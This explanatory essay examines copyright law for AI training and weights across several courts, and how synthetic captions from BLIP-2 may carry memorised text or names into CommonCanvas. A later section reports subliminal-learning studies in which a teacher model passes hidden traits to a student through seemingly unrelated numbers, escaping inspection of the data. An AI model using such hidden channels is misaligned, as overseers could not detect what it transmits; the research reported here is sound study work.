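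He sets two limits, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers must have lawful access, so they may not collect from obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. A robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors what they may collect, is enough, and a sentence in a site's terms of use may be too, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This does not necessarily contradict the Hamburg appeal court, which was judging the software of 2021. But the developer of a captioner trained on images collected in 2026 may have to respect objections that LAION could ignore.

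Szpunar also addresses the objection that generative AI harms the market for the works it learns from. EU copyright exceptions must pass the three-step test: they must be special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. According to the table of contents of *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), training passes all three steps. If that is right for a chatbot that summarises news, a model that describes photographs should pass the test more easily.

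Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have begun deliberating and have not announced a date for judgment. If they follow his main advice, they will leave the training questions undecided, and his remarks on the exception, some of which he calls provisional, will remain one adviser's view.

### What it means for weights to be a copy

A copy doesn't have to look like the original. US law counts as a copy any object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine. The EU's directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". A JPEG file stores only numbers that describe patterns of light and dark, but people accept that it is a copy of the photograph.

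Weights and JPEGs are both numbers, but opening a JPEG always produces its photograph, while a model can't produce most of the works it was trained on, whatever the prompt. The size of BLIP-2's Q-Former illustrates why this is to be expected. It has 188 million weights and was trained on 129 million images. At four bytes per weight, that is about six bytes per image. The smallest image that LAION-400M accepted was five kilobytes, so the Q-Former can't hold more than a tiny fraction of what it learned from.

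But individual works can differ from the average. Models sometimes memorise an item that appeared many times in their training data, as Stable Diffusion did with the portrait that Lee and colleagues discuss. The practical question is therefore which works a particular model has memorised, and whether a court will consider them copies.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in England over the use of millions of its pictures. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the finished model was an illegal import. English law forbids people from importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. An article made abroad can count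 as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed.

In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of Getty's argument. She held that an "article" could be intangible, so a set of downloaded weights could qualify. But she also held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. The training program had handled copies of photographs elsewhere and adjusted the weights in response, so the weights contained learned patterns rather than the photographs themselves. Getty had not tried to prove that the weights stored its photographs, arguing instead that it was enough that making the model had involved copying.

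The ruling is therefore narrower than many accounts of it suggest. The judge rejected the idea that a model is a copy merely because its makers copied works to train it. She didn't have to decide what follows when a claimant shows that a model has memorised a specific picture. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the hearing. Unless that court disagrees, the High Court's reading is the best English authority, and it favours people who download models trained on LAION.

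### GEMA v. OpenAI

A week after the *Getty* judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled that a model can contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had found that ChatGPT would produce the lyrics of well-known songs, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes, and sued over nine of the songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) describes the prompts as simple, such as a request for the chorus of the hit "Atemlos".

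Because ChatGPT produced the lyrics nearly word for word in response to a simple request, the court concluded that the model's weights had to contain them in some form from which a machine could reproduce them. GEMA didn't need to know what OpenAI had trained on. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and doesn't always give the same answer, but the court was not persuaded. As Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* summarises it, storing a work as probability values makes no legal difference, since people can still get the work back out.

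The Munich judges rejected OpenAI's defense under the text-and-data-mining exception. They agreed with the Hamburg court that the exception covers assembling a training set, but held that it doesn't cover copies that end up inside the model, because those copies don't serve analysis. Szpunar's broader reading of the exception favors OpenAI, but the company can't count on it unless the Court of Justice adopts it. The Munich judges considered the wording so clear that they declined to refer the question to that court.

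The judges ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, disclose its use of them and pay damages. OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. On 31 July 2026 the Regional Court also ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, says Suno may no longer copy the songs or train on them without permission. It adds that this ruling isn't final either and that the OpenAI appeal was still open.

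Critics think the court inferred too much from limited evidence. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on an intellectual property blog, points out that some of the evidence was as short as a 25-word chorus. It argues that a model doesn't store a work in any one place. Memorised text comes from many weights working together, and the same weights support the model's general command of the language. On this view, treating the whole model as a copy of a song defines reproduction too broadly.

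The point about location is weak, because a work scattered across a file is still in the file if a machine can reliably rebuild it. James Grimmelmann and A. Feder Cooper make a similar argument in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). The point about length is better, because the shorter the match, the more likely that a model with a good command of German would produce it without having stored it. Such a model could easily produce an eight-word caption by coincidence, but is unlikely to produce the whole chorus of a known song that way.

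A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) had already called it reasonable to argue that a model may itself be a copy. At the hearing in *Like Company*, a judge had also asked Google's lawyers whether they accepted that there was a risk of memorisation, Hong reported for Courthouse News. They conceded that memorisation can't be completely ruled out in a statistical system, but said there was no evidence of it in that case.

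### How far the two rulings conflict

In November 2025, an English court ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights were not a copy of Getty's photographs, and a German court ruled that a model's weights did contain copies of song lyrics. The facts explain much of the difference. Getty didn't claim that the weights contained its photographs, while GEMA showed that the model could output the lyrics. A judge could follow both rulings by asking whether the model contains each particular work. Training on a photograph would not by itself make the weights a copy of it, but a model that can recite "Atemlos" would contain a copy of the song's lyrics. The Copyright Office's report takes roughly this position. It says that weights may be copies of works the model has memorised, and that people who copy such weights may then infringe even if they had no part in the training.

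*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the American case closest to that situation. Sarah Andersen and other artists sued in California in 2023 over their works in LAION's datasets. They claim that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of those works, and that distributing the model therefore distributes the works. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick found this plausible enough to proceed. He also let the claim continue against another defendant, the art site DeviantArt, which had built a product on the model but had not trained it. A builder who downloads BLIP-2 is in a similar position. Orrick did not decide whether the claim is true, which depends on evidence about what the weights contain. The court's timetable put the trial in 2027.

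Even if the artists prove that the weights are a copy, an American defendant can still plead fair use. In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed that Claude's weights held compressed copies of the authors' books and still found the training fair. In Germany, the same proof would almost settle the question of infringement under the Munich court's reasoning.

### Applying this to a captioner

A captioner takes in images and outputs only text, so GEMA's method of asking for a work and comparing the output can't prove that BLIP-2 has stored a photograph. An expert might find another way to recover an image from the weights, but a claimant would have to show that it works. The legal risk is more likely to come from text. The language model could have memorised a passage from its training text, and the captioner could also have memorised a long agency description that appeared beside many copies of the same picture.

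The builder's copyright risk depends partly on whether they run the captioner themselves. Someone who runs BLIP-2 or Florence-2 on their own machines copies the weights when downloading them and again when loading them. If those weights contain protected text, the builder has reproduced it, even if no caption repeats any of it. Someone who sends pictures to Gemini never holds the weights, so that risk stays with Google. Open models are usually preferred and are easier to document, but they make the user responsible for another set of copies. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns of a related effect on a larger scale, that a rash decision could push Europe towards AI that large foreign companies offer only as a service, without settling creators' consent or pay.

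The Munich court also held OpenAI responsible for infringing outputs because the company controlled the process, and said that responsibility might shift to a user only if the user deliberately provoked such an output. A dataset builder who runs a captioner locally with a fixed prompt such as "describe this image" both operates the model and writes the prompt, so the builder has nobody else to blame if a caption copies protected text.

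People who receive only the captions are in a much better position. CommonCatalog contains photographs and captions but none of BLIP-2's weights, so a person who downloads it has not copied those weights, whatever a court decides about them. But CommonCanvas uses OpenCLIP's text encoder and Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, so anyone who runs it holds their weights and faces the same question about them. The text encoder outputs only numbers, so it would be hard to show that it can reproduce anyone's work. The autoencoder produces pictures, so it needs closer examination.

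The table shows the position as of December 2026. It applies only if the captions themselves copy nothing, and it does not cover the argument that unlawful training taints them anyway.

| Where, and which question | State of the law | Someone who runs the captioner | Someone who only receives the captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, training | Two trial judges found it fair use for chatbots, for different reasons; no ruling on a captioner | Didn't make the training copies, so isn't directly liable for them | Same, and further removed |
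| United States, weights | Undecided; *Andersen* is the test for models trained on LAION | May copy memorised works by downloading the weights, but can plead fair use | Holds no weights |
| European Union, training | Hamburg allowed the making of LAION's dataset; Szpunar would generally allow training, subject to opt-outs; the Court of Justice has not ruled | Can ask the captioner's makers about lawful access and opt-outs; must meet the same conditions if fine-tuning it on other people's images | Has no training copies to justify |
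| Germany, weights | A copy of whatever the model can be made to recite, according to Munich; under appeal | May infringe by storing the weights in Germany, if someone shows that they contain a protected work | Holds no weights |
| England, training | No ruling, because Getty dropped the claim | Not liable for training that others did abroad | Same |
| England, weights | Not an infringing copy merely because of how the makers trained the model; Getty has appealed | May download and use the weights on the High Court's reading; memorised works remain an open question | Receives no article that could be an infringing copy of the training images |

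## Testing what passes into the captions and the new model

Most people who use a captioned dataset have only the photographs and captions, so any copied material they inherit from the captioner must be in the captions or in a model trained on them. Researchers can test both for it.

### The telephoning argument

Gokaslan and colleagues argue that almost nothing passes from the captioner's training pictures into the captions or the new model. Their method, telephoning, uses two collections of pictures and two models. A captioner learns to turn pictures into captions from the first collection, which here comes mostly from LAION. It then captions the second collection, the Creative Commons photographs. An image generator learns to turn captions into pictures using only those photographs and their captions.

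The supplement to *CommonCanvas* states this formally. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the captioner writes caption y for photograph x, and p(x | y) the probability that the generator assigns to x given the prompt y. Training maximises the expected value of log p(x | y), with y drawn from q(y | x), summed over all the Creative Commons photographs. No LAION picture appears in that sum, so LAION can influence the generator's training only through q, the captioner.

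In the team's example, BLIP-2 captioned a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". From that caption, CommonCanvas generated a cartoon dog that doesn't look like Snoopy. The caption left out his name and nearly everything that makes him recognisable.

The caption holds too little data for anyone to rebuild the photograph from it. Before captioning, the team cropped each photograph and shrank it to at most 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 bytes at three bytes per pixel. The caption has 45 characters at one byte each, so an image of that size is about 17,500 times larger. Even a compressed JPEG of 60 kilobytes would be about 1,300 times larger than the caption.

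### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio compares a caption with the picture it describes. In CommonCatalog that picture is an openly licensed photograph, which the dataset includes in full alongside the caption, so losing 99.99% of it in captioning protects nobody. The unlicensed material is in LAION's pictures and alt text. It can reach a caption only through the captioner's weights, and the ratio doesn't measure what passes through them.

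Several things that the weights may hold would fit easily into 45 characters: a short piece of alt text memorized word for word, a name, or the link between a name and an appearance. That link allows a captioner to write "Snoopy", which takes up six bytes, under an unlabeled drawing.

Each caption is short, but if CommonCatalog's 67 million captions average 45 characters, they total about 3 gigabytes of text. That is roughly four times the size of the weights in BLIP-2's Q-Former, at four bytes per weight. So size alone can't rule out that the captions together carry a good deal of what BLIP-2 learned.

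Gokaslan and colleagues' argument needs the caption to be generic and to leave out whatever is sensitive in the picture. They state this condition but assume it more than they test it, and their own supplement includes the captions that name Elsa and Pikachu. They also write that CommonCatalog has no access to "anything that is similar to" the images BLIP-2 learned from. That claim is too strong, because Flickr users photograph toys, posters and people in costume, and so do the people whose pictures LAION lists.

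### How often captioners repeat their training text

Early captioning models often repeated captions from their training data. *Show and Tell* (2016) describes one trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. Its best caption for a new picture was already in the training set 80% of the time, though about half of its top fifteen were new. *Where to put the Image in an Image Caption Generator* (2017) reports that 7% of the captions people wrote for COCO's test pictures also repeated a training caption, but the models it tested did this far more often. None of those models used more than 14% of the words they had seen in training, while people used between 29% and 47%.

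Those models were trained on small datasets, so their rates are weak evidence about a captioner trained on 129 million images. Comparable figures for current captioners are hard to find. Gokaslan and colleagues report only that the synthetic captions contain fewer distinct three-word sequences than captions written by people or taken from the web.

A repeat rate can also mislead, as the human 7% suggests. Two people who see a man with a frisbee may well write the same sentence without copying each other. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in the language model OLMo 2 32B. They gave it the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data and checked whether its next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) matched the original exactly. They did for 7.54% of the passages. For comparable passages outside the training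 data, which the model can't have memorised, the rate was about 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was only predictable writing.

Many BLIP-2 captions are about ten tokens long. If some of them match LAION's alt text exactly, a fair share of the matches will be coincidence. That share is probably larger than it would be for Wikipedia text, because short descriptions of common scenes are easier to predict than encyclopaedia prose.

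*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) gives clearer evidence that the wording of alt text can pass into captions. It used BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, to caption images from Conceptual Captions and YFCC100M. For a picture of a small boy sitting in fallen leaves, one caption ends in "stock photo" and two others in "stock image". Unless the picture had a watermark, these phrases must have come from the many web pages that sell photographs. They are harmless in copyright terms because nobody owns them, but they show that a captioner can add text that has nothing to do with the picture.

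*Captured by Captions* (2025) found that CLIP models memorise most strongly the images whose captions are imprecise or wrong. This held even when a model saw each of about seven million YFCC100M images only once. One caption in the paper begins "I have not had time to develop individual captions for these". A builder looking for memorised alt text should therefore start with captions that describe their images poorly.

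CLIP doesn't write captions. For models that do, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) still listed finding out what they had memorised about their training images as an open question. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) have since made some progress in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*. They corrupt an image and measure how much the model's response changes, which differs between images it was trained on and other images. The method can work from the model's text output alone. It can help someone find out whether a captioner was trained on a particular photograph, but it doesn't show that anything from that photograph turns up in the captions of other people's pictures.

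### Names and looks

Links between names and looks are the most likely thing to pass into a caption. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how a model stores these links. They invented 100 people, generated portraits and written descriptions of each, and trained Gemma 3 4B to name them from either the portraits or the descriptions alone. Models trained on one kind could also name people from the other, though less accurately. The links transferred better from portraits to descriptions than the other way. Larger models were more accurate on both kinds, but the share that transferred stayed about the same.

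Each invented person had up to 100 portraits or descriptions in training, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary web data. It does suggest that licensing all of a captioner's pictures may not be enough to make it clean, because its language model could have learned from text what a cartoon character looks like and name the character when it appears in a picture.

Captioners of BLIP's generation were usually criticized for naming too little. *CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared multimodal models trained on web captions with models trained on synthetic ones. Those trained on synthetic captions stopped improving early and described well-known people, places and events only in general terms. For one image, the web caption identifies a male northern cardinal feeding its young, while the synthetic caption is "Two birds sitting on a tree branch".

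Yu and colleagues trace the loss to the captioners' training data. When Google's researchers built Conceptual Captions, they replaced specific names with general words, so that a caption about Justin Timberlake at a festival in Tennessee became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". A captioner trained on such text learns to do the same. This supports the telephoning argument for older captioners, but their captions are generic largely because names had already been removed from part of their training data, which has little to do with compression.

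Yu and colleagues saw the missing names as a defect. They had ChatGPT merge each synthetic caption with the original alt text, then trained an open language model to do the same at scale. The merged captions restore the names, along with anything else worth copying from the alt text.

Current captioners name and transcribe much more. *Z-Image* (2025), a report on the image generator of the same name, describes a captioner that first reads all the text in a picture and then uses it to write the caption. The developers also give the captioner information about each picture so it can correctly name public figures, landmarks and events. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Qwen-Image's developers have a vision-language model fill in a structured record with separate fields for the description, the style, any watermark and the text in the picture.

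Transcription undermines the telephoning argument even for the picture being captioned. If a photograph shows a poster with a poem on it, the caption may lose the photograph's colours and composition, but a full transcript preserves the poem exactly. The photographer's Creative Commons licence doesn't cover the poet's words. This problem comes from the picture, so it would arise even if the captioner's own training data had no copyright or consent problems. Storing the transcript and the description in separate fields lets a builder remove the transcript and keep the description.

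### Style leakage

Wrong names in captions can also do harm. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) describe "style leakage" in *Public Domain 12M*, their paper on PD12M. Suppose a captioning model adds a living painter's name to the caption of a nineteenth-century landscape that resembles her work. A generator trained on many such captions will learn to connect her name with that look. Users who type her name will consistently get that look and may conclude that her paintings were in the training data, though none were.

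The team captioned its pictures with Florence-2, then checked the captions against a list of artists associated with the image generator Midjourney and removed every mention of an artist who was alive after 1954. In many countries copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and the paper appeared in 2024, so the cut-off roughly separates artists whose work may still be protected from those whose work is not.

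Removing listed names from the captions is easy and breaks the link between a name and a look. But it doesn't protect anyone missing from the list, which may include less famous painters, photographers and fictional characters. The captions also still describe the style. That is no legal problem, because copyright doesn't protect style, but it means the remedy doesn't help a painter who objects to the imitation itself.

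### Comparing a caption with what it might copy

The substantial-similarity test gives different answers for a plain caption, a caption that names a character and a memorised sentence.

A court comparing the caption "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears" with a drawing of Snoopy would first remove the facts and ideas, which are that the drawing shows a dog, that it is a cartoon and which parts are black. Nothing in the caption would then be left to compare.

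The caption "An image of elsa from frozen" very probably doesn't infringe Disney's copyright. It contains a name and a film title, and US copyright protects neither by itself. Disney's copyright in the character covers things such as her appearance and her part in the story, which the caption doesn't include. Disney could cite the broad reading of *Micro Star*, but the game levels in that case told new stories about the hero, and the caption doesn't tell a story. A picture of Elsa that a generator draws from the caption is more likely to infringe, because a court would compare it with the film, including the braid, face and dress.

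Suppose a photo agency once described a picture with the sentence "Fishermen haul their nets at first light while the storm drags its grey skirts off the bay", and a captioner produces the same sentence for a Creative Commons photograph of a different harbour. Copyright protects the agency's wording, though not the fishermen, nets or weather it describes, and the caption repeats every word. The builder could argue that one sentence is too little to matter, or plead fair use, but would struggle to argue coincidence, especially if LAION lists the agency's page. The compression ratio doesn't help here either, because the caption is as long as the text it copies.

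A dataset might contain millions of plain captions, thousands of names and a few copied sentences. The copied sentences are the main copyright risk in the captions themselves, while the names matter more for what a generator may learn to draw.

### What CommonCanvas can draw

Gokaslan and colleagues gave the same prompts to CommonCanvas and Stable Diffusion 2. Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognisable Elsa when asked for her from *Frozen*, and produced something like a film poster with a misshapen Disney logo for "the lion king", while CommonCanvas did neither. The team also tried "Snoopy" and prompts that only hint at a character, such as "ice princess" and "A teenage wizard with round glasses". CommonCanvas's pictures resembled the famous characters less than Stable Diffusion 2's did, but the team acknowledges some that closely resemble Elsa, an Indiana Jones who looks like Harrison Ford,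 and a likeness of Harry Potter. When prompted with the names of six people, including Bill Gates, Kim Kardashian and Barack Obama, CommonCanvas produced worse likenesses than Stable Diffusion 2 but could still draw some public figures.

This evidence is qualitative, since the paper shows a few pictures side by side and doesn't count how often each model produced a likeness. The results also have several possible explanations. *Frozen* came out in November 2013, and the Flickr photographs date from 2004 to 2014, so few of them can show Elsa. CommonCanvas is weak at faces in general, which would make its portraits of celebrities poor whatever the captions contained.

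The likenesses that remain are just as hard to explain. They could come from Flickr photographs of costumes and film merchandise, from BLIP-2 captions that name the characters, or from OpenCLIP, the text encoder, which was trained on LAION. OpenCLIP processes every prompt and may already associate "ice princess" with descriptions close to Elsa's. To isolate the effect of the captions, someone would have to train two generators on the same photographs with the same text encoder but different captions, then compare the likenesses. Gokaslan and colleagues trained versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on subsets of LAION's pictures with either the original captions or BLIP-2's, but they measured the quality of the generated pictures and how well they matched their prompts, not likenesses.

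Their tests of picture quality were more systematic. Raters saw a prompt and two pictures in random order, one from CommonCanvas and one from Stable Diffusion 2, and chose the one they preferred. They preferred the small commercial version of CommonCanvas 37% of the time and the small non-commercial version 38%, where 50% would be a tie. For the large version, the difference from Stable Diffusion 2 was not statistically significant. But the large version's main network has about 2.6 billion weights, compared with 865 million in Stable Diffusion 2's. The result shows that a larger generator can match Stable Diffusion 2 with less than 3% of the data, but not that the licensed photographs are as good as LAION's.

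Image quality also affects the leakage comparison, because a generator that draws badly will fail to draw Snoopy even if the captions it was trained on often name him. The large version would be the fairest to test, but the comparisons for characters and celebrities used the small versions.

The supplement also includes an estimate of how many training pictures a generator could memorise outright. The autoencoder compresses each 256-by-256-pixel picture to 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 numbers. If every weight could store one of those numbers, the small network could hold about 200,000 pictures and the large one about 600,000, both less than 1% of the 67 million. Any picture the main network did memorise would be a licensed Flickr photograph, not one of LAION's.

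### Whether memorised text survives distillation

Training on a captioner's output resembles distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from another, the teacher. Researchers have measured what happens to memorised text when both are language models.

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a large teacher model on a million web passages. They trained one small model directly on the same passages, as a baseline, and another as the teacher's student. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens of it, produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not, the student had memorised 18.

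That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A caption dataset contains only the captioner's output text, so a second experiment, in which the student trained on text the teacher had written, is closer to captioning. This time the student inherited 50 passages that the baseline had not memorised. The number is higher but still small, even though the researchers had prompted the teacher with the openings of its own training passages, which made recitation as easy as possible. A captioner that labels new photographs is not given such openings.

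The same difference limits the relevance of *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025). It shows that a student model can learn facts that its teacher memorised, even if the student never saw them, but the student learns them from the teacher's full probabilities, which CommonCatalog doesn't include.

Results for translation are less reassuring. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared students trained on a teacher's translations with models of the same size trained on the original human ones. The teacher's output contained only 18.4% of the original translations, yet the students exactly reproduced 3.4% more of the originals than the comparison models did. The students also showed 57% more extractive memorisation, where a model gives the complete translation after seeing at most three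 quarters of the source sentence.

The 3.4% may mean little, because the students were better translators and a good translation will sometimes match the original. The 57% is harder to dismiss, because a model can't translate words it hasn't seen. But it is a relative increase in a rare event, and the students still memorised less than their teachers. Both studies agree that a student can learn a memorised passage if the teacher recites it in the training text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) makes the same argument about developers who train on a competitor's output. Whether a captioner passes on memorised text therefore depends mostly on whether it writes that text in its captions, where a builder can search for it.

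### Subliminal learning

One line of research suggests that a search of the text could miss traits passed from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also became fond of owls, an effect they call subliminal learning. The effect occurred when the teacher and student started from the same base model, and a summary by Nature Asia gives the example of GPT-4.1 for both. According to the summary, the mechanism is still unclear and the traits were simple.

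Later work shows that this condition is not absolute, though it still matters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) paired small language models as teacher and student, some identical and others differing in starting weights, training data, size or design. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student, and in those cases the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. When their designs differed, only 14% of students exceeded every control, and the median increase was 2.5 points.

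Two studies from November 2026 extend this to models that handle pictures. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained a teacher to prefer one animal, then had it count coloured shapes in pictures and write numbers from a range that depended on the count. Students with the same base model, trained on those pictures and numbers, chose the teacher's animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than control students did. They also used more of the teacher's words and phrases when explaining their choices.

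*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to image generation. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on numbers from a teacher model with a favourite animal, colour, pattern or art style. The image generator Qwen-Image uses Qwen3-VL-8B as its text encoder, so they replaced the encoder with a trained copy. With the copy trained on the cat-loving teacher's numbers, the generator drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Owls rose by 7.9 points on a suitable prompt. Colours and art styles rose by less than one point, and patterns didn't rise at all. A teacher that hated cats also led to more cats, so the topic transferred more than the preference.

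CommonCanvas hardly meets the conditions for this. The network that learned from BLIP-2's captions didn't start from the same weights as BLIP-2. OpenCLIP processes the captions, but the team computed its outputs once, before training, so training on the captions never changed its weights. The risk would be more realistic if someone fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on the GPIC captions, which it wrote, and then used the fine-tuned model as a text encoder.

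Experiments on subliminal learning have shown the transfer of a favourite animal, a facial feature or some turns of phrase, but none has shown a photograph or a paragraph passing through unrelated data. Copyright does not protect a tendency to draw cats, so these results give little support so far to a claim of copying. They are still a good reason not to promise that a model inherits nothing from its captioner.

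### A test for dataset builders

A builder can look for copied text, names and likenesses directly. None of the steps needs access to LAION's pictures.

1. Compare the captions with LAION's alt text. Ignore capitals and punctuation. Count the captions that match a whole piece of alt text, and count separately those that share a run of twelve or more words with one. Then have people write captions for a sample of the same photographs and count their matches in the same way. If 2% of the synthetic captions match and 1.5% of the human ones do, about three quarters of the matches need no explanation beyond ordinary language. Read all the long matches, and search for leftovers such as "stock photo" and the names of agencies.

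2. Search every caption for names. A sample is not enough: if 3,000 random captions contain no names, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, which would be 67,000 captions in CommonCatalog. Use lists of characters, brands and artists, plus software that recognises names in general, since no list is complete. For some of the hits, look at the photograph and at any text that the captioner received with it. A name printed on a shirt came from the picture. A name that appears in neither place came from the weights.

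3. Prompt the trained generator. Use names, indirect descriptions such as "ice princess", and invented names as a control. Make perhaps 50 pictures per prompt, and ask people who don't know which model made them to say whom each one shows. Then train a second generator on the same photographs after removing the names from the captions. If a likeness disappears, the names were responsible. If it remains, suspect the photographs or the text encoder, and repeat the test with an encoder that did not learn from LAION.

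The last step, training the new model, is expensive, but it doesn't need the whole dataset. Gokaslan and colleagues found that ten million images were enough for stable training.

The alt-text search covers only one of the captioner's sources, so it would miss, for example, a sentence that BLIP-2's language model learned from a novel. It would also miss close paraphrases. If a long, polished caption matches nothing in LAION, the builder should search for it elsewhere on the web.

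Someone who has the captioner's weights can also test directly for memorisation by adapting the method of Cooper and colleagues. The tester shows the captioner an image from its training set and calculates the probability it gives to the original alt text, then does the same for N comparable images that appeared online after its training ended. If k of those controls score at least as high as the training image, the p-value is (1 + k) / (N + 1). If four of 999 controls do, the p-value is 0.005, so ordinary predictability is an unlikely explanation. A high p-value doesn't prove that the captioner has forgotten the text, because it might still produce it in response to a different prompt.

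The first two steps are best run before anyone trains on the dataset, when a builder can easily delete a copied sentence or replace "Elsa" with "a cartoon character". Once a generator has been trained on the captions, correcting them doesn't change its weights.

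## Whether a wrong upstream taints captions that copy nothing

Suppose a builder deletes every copied sentence that those searches turn up, so that the remaining captions reproduce nobody's protected expression. A court then rules that the captioner's makers infringed copyright when they trained it. The ruling doesn't change the captions' wording, but it means that they came from an unlawfully trained model.

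Current US copyright law gives the owners of the training images no claim over captions that copy nothing, though two scholars have proposed a rule that would give them one.

### The ordinary rule

A copyright owner has to show that the defendant copied protected expression. A builder whose captions contain none doesn't need a fair use defense. The captioner's makers remain liable for the copies they made in training. Using the finished captioner doesn't normally make the builder share that liability, because the training was over before the builder got involved. A builder who had commissioned the captioner would be in a weaker position.

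*The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* (2017), by Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, examines how different branches of intellectual property law treat people who infringe a right while making something that doesn't itself infringe. The title refers to a rule in American criminal procedure that excludes evidence the police found by following up an illegal search. Lemley concludes that copyright law has no equivalent rule for finished products, so a copyright owner can neither stop the sale of a non-infringing product nor collect damages for it.

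He relies partly on two reverse-engineering cases. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company copied Sega's code to learn what a cartridge needed to run on Sega's console, and then wrote its own games. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a company copied the PlayStation's built-in software while writing a program that played PlayStation games on a computer. In both cases, a federal appeals court held that the copying was fair use, as a step towards a product that was the company's own work.

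Those rulings excused the copying, whereas here the court has refused to, so *Sheldon v. MGM* (1940) is more useful. MGM infringed a play by copying parts of it into a film, but the Supreme Court let the playwrights recover only a fifth of the film's profits because the rest came from other things, such as the actors. If copyright owners can't claim the uncopied parts of a film that infringed, it is hard to see how they could claim captions that copy nothing.

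Copyright sometimes restricts more than the copied material. Lemley mentions a judge who halted the release of the film *12 Monkeys* because one scene showed the plaintiff's copyrighted chair, and a writer who lost all rights in his own unauthorised *Rocky* sequel. But both the film and the sequel contained someone else's protected work.

The hardest case for the rule is a builder who also infringes. If a captioner's weights contain a memorised passage from a novel, a builder who downloads and runs the model may infringe the novelist's copyright, and the captions would then result from the builder's own wrong. On Lemley's account, the novelist could sue over the copy in the weights but couldn't claim the captions.

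Trade secret law is stricter. A company that steals a trade secret can be liable for products that don't contain it, even if it used the secret only to work out what to avoid. Courts may also impose a "head-start" injunction, which keeps the company off the market for the amount of time the theft saved it. So if a captioner's makers had trained it on a confidential archive stolen from an agency, the agency might have a claim against later products. Pictures on public web pages aren't secret, so LAION's contents don't raise this problem.

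Lemley gives the example of a researcher who uses a patented microscope without permission and discovers a drug. The drug doesn't infringe the microscope patent, but patent owners have sometimes asked for royalties based on the value of a researcher's discovery, and it is unclear whether the law allows this. A captioner is a tool much like the microscope, but copyright law doesn't allow copyright owners to collect that kind of royalty.

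### Lemley's three factors

Lemley doesn't think a taint rule is always wrong. He asks courts and legislators to consider three things before extending an owner's rights to a non-infringing product:

- How different and how valuable is the defendant's own contribution? The more the defendant has added, the weaker the case for giving the owner control over the result.
- Did the defendant infringe deliberately? A harsher remedy can push a deliberate infringer into buying a licence, but it can't deter someone who doesn't know they are infringing.
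- Would the infringement otherwise go undetected? If owners rarely catch infringers, the law may need to punish more severely the few they do catch.

He is wary of extending the last factor to owners who detect an infringement but earn little from suing, because it isn't obvious how much they should earn. He worries more generally about overreach. An owner who controls non-infringing products gains something that lies outside the right and that nobody could have foreseen, so the prospect does little to encourage new work, while the person who made the product certainly loses.

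CommonCatalog does well on all of these factors. Gokaslan and colleagues contributed tens of millions of licensed photographs, which account for most of the dataset's usefulness. They knew that BLIP-2 was trained on LAION, but they didn't train it, and using a published research model is not deliberate infringement of the photographs it was trained on. BLIP-2's makers also named their training data openly, so nobody needs a special rule to find out what it was.

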